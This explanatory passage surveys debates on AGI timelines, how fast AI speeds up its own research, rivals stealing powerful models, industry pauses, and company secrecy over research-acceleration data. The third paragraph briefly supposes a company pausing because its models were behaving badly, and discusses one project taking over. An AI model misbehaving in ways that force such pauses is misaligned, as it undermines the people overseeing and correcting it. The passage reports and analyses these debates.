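In her February essay, Cotra recalled that ten years earlier people had mostly argued about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. By 2026, even some people who worried little about extinction expected AGI within five years, or thought it had already arrived. She believes they often mean something milder by the term, which makes their AGI forecasts look early and the period between AGI and superintelligence look long. People who give the same date for AGI may disagree about almost everything that follows. Some expect it to keep the richest economies growing at 2% a year for a little longer, or to add half a percentage point to that rate, while others expect the equivalent of first contact with a far more advanced species.

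Yudkowsky and Christiano's last disagreement in 2021, about how long self-improving AI would stay slower than human researchers, also remains unresolved, because AI at Anthropic still can't improve itself without people's help. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI's contribution could have grown from a 1.2-fold speed-up to 1.7-fold in six months, the stage in which people and AI do research together may be much shorter than Christiano once expected. It may last much longer if METR has mistaken better management or an unusually good year for the effect of AI.

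Hanson thought in 2008 that innovations would leak to rivals and so keep any one project from taking over. Christiano and the AI Futures Project now also expect leaks, but see them as a danger because they think China could steal the methods for building a very powerful AI, and perhaps the AI itself. A company that had paused because its models were behaving badly would then have to resume work or fall behind a less careful rival. Christiano therefore wants the leading companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Lifland and colleagues would prefer a pause across the whole industry, followed by an international agreement.

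Secrecy has also created a new dispute. In 2021 both sides could look at the same graphs of chess ratings and language models, and argue about which mattered. Now the most informative data on whether AI research is accelerating belong to the companies doing the research. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for withholding its data, since publishing how to speed up research would help others do it. But the people who have to decide whether to slow AI development can't see the evidence they need, which Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena.
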